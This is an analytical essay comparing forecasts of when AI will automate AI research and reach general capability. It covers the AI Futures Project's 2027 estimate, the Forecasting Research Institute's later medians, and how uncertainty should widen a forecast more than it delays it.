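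AI experts have sometimes forecast progress in their field better than outsiders. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record on other kinds of question, expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

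Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted on some measures and faster on another. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's page pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of the month. The best model scored about 75%. The record had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so it had risen only about half as much as predicted. Fifteen months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, but by Naam's measure of real work, progress was still far behind it.

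These cases aren't a fair sample, but they show a pattern. The forecasts that predicted too early a date were mostly about products that must work reliably for anyone who uses them. Those that predicted too late a date were often about whether AI could do something at all, especially when a test could show it. The fourth premise therefore seems right about the first kind of forecast and wrong about many of the second. General AI, defined as AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, needs both ability and reliability, so a forecast based only on ability is likely to be too early.

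### Where forecasts stand

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast the arrival of a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only an even chance of it before 2029.

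Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. They also extended several recent trends. The trend in *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027, the speed-ups that staff reported in their own work gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now automates gave late 2027. When they kept only the simulated histories from their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

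The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods draw on the same few months at one company. Forecasts from the automation figures also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% in early 2028. If the log-odds rise steadily instead, the share reaches 99% around June 2027. But "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so a company could reach 100% by this measure and still need its researchers. Claude itself also gave some of the ratings.

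The more serious doubt is about research taste. In the typical simulated history that matched METR's estimate, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That autumn, OpenAI's researchers and METR's staff still found agents' judgement weak. If the model's estimate of current taste is too high, its explanation of the speed-up is probably wrong, and February 2027 is too early.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens in the present century. The main forecasts are about different things:

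| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company prefers AI to the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents work like an employee or intern | About ten years |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
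| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

Differences in definition explain much of the gap between the first row and the last two, because AI could take over research at one company long before it could do better than lawyers, teachers and accountants. But these differences explain little of the gap between the second row and the last two. Beating top experts is harder than beating a professional at the 90th percentile, which should make the AI Futures Project's date the later one. However, the institute's milestone covers every occupation, so one that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. That might account for several years, but hardly for twenty.

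Removing the conditions attached to the two forecasts doesn't close the gap either, because both would move later. If an expert's median is 2050 assuming the milestone comes this century, but she gives a 10% chance that it doesn't, then she gives it only a 45% chance of coming by 2050, and her unconditional median is later. The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, and including it would make those dates later too.

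The institute's panel answered before OpenAI's mathematics results of October and METR's estimate of November, so some members would probably give earlier dates now. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens once AI does AI research. The AI Futures Project expects the other occupations to follow very quickly. Someone who thinks the need for experiments and chips will limit progress can accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect general AI many years later.

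### Later or only wider

Not knowing where the ceiling lies is a better reason to widen a forecast than to push it later. Suppose a forecaster extends a trend and finds that general AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032. She then admits that the present approach might fall short. If it does, she expects a further wait after 2032, averaging six years and following the same random pattern as before.

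| Chance that the present approach falls short | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 30% | 2028 | 2030 | 2038 |
| 60% | 2029 | 2033 | 2042 |

If she gives the approach a 30% chance of falling short, her median moves less than a year later, while the date by which she is 90% confident of general AI moves seven years later. Her median moves a long way only if she thinks the approach will probably fall short, so the argument doesn't give much reason for a later median unless the second premise is likely. The evidence from real work makes a delay of a few years quite plausible, but it doesn't show that general AI needs a new approach.

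The early dates barely change in any row. Even a forecaster who thinks the present approach will probably fail would still forecast a 10% chance of general AI by 2029, if her original trend was sound. The argument therefore doesn't support ignoring early dates.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that people understand much less about how much this will speed up AI progress or what risks it will bring. It still recommends some preparation, because the direct risks could be serious and disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash.

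The date does affect which preparations make sense. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, which would be very costly if a Superhuman AI Researcher were still 20 years away. Naam doubts the early dates but wants every AI company to publish detailed data on how its AI performs in real work. That would cost far less than a pause and help governments notice if he is wrong.
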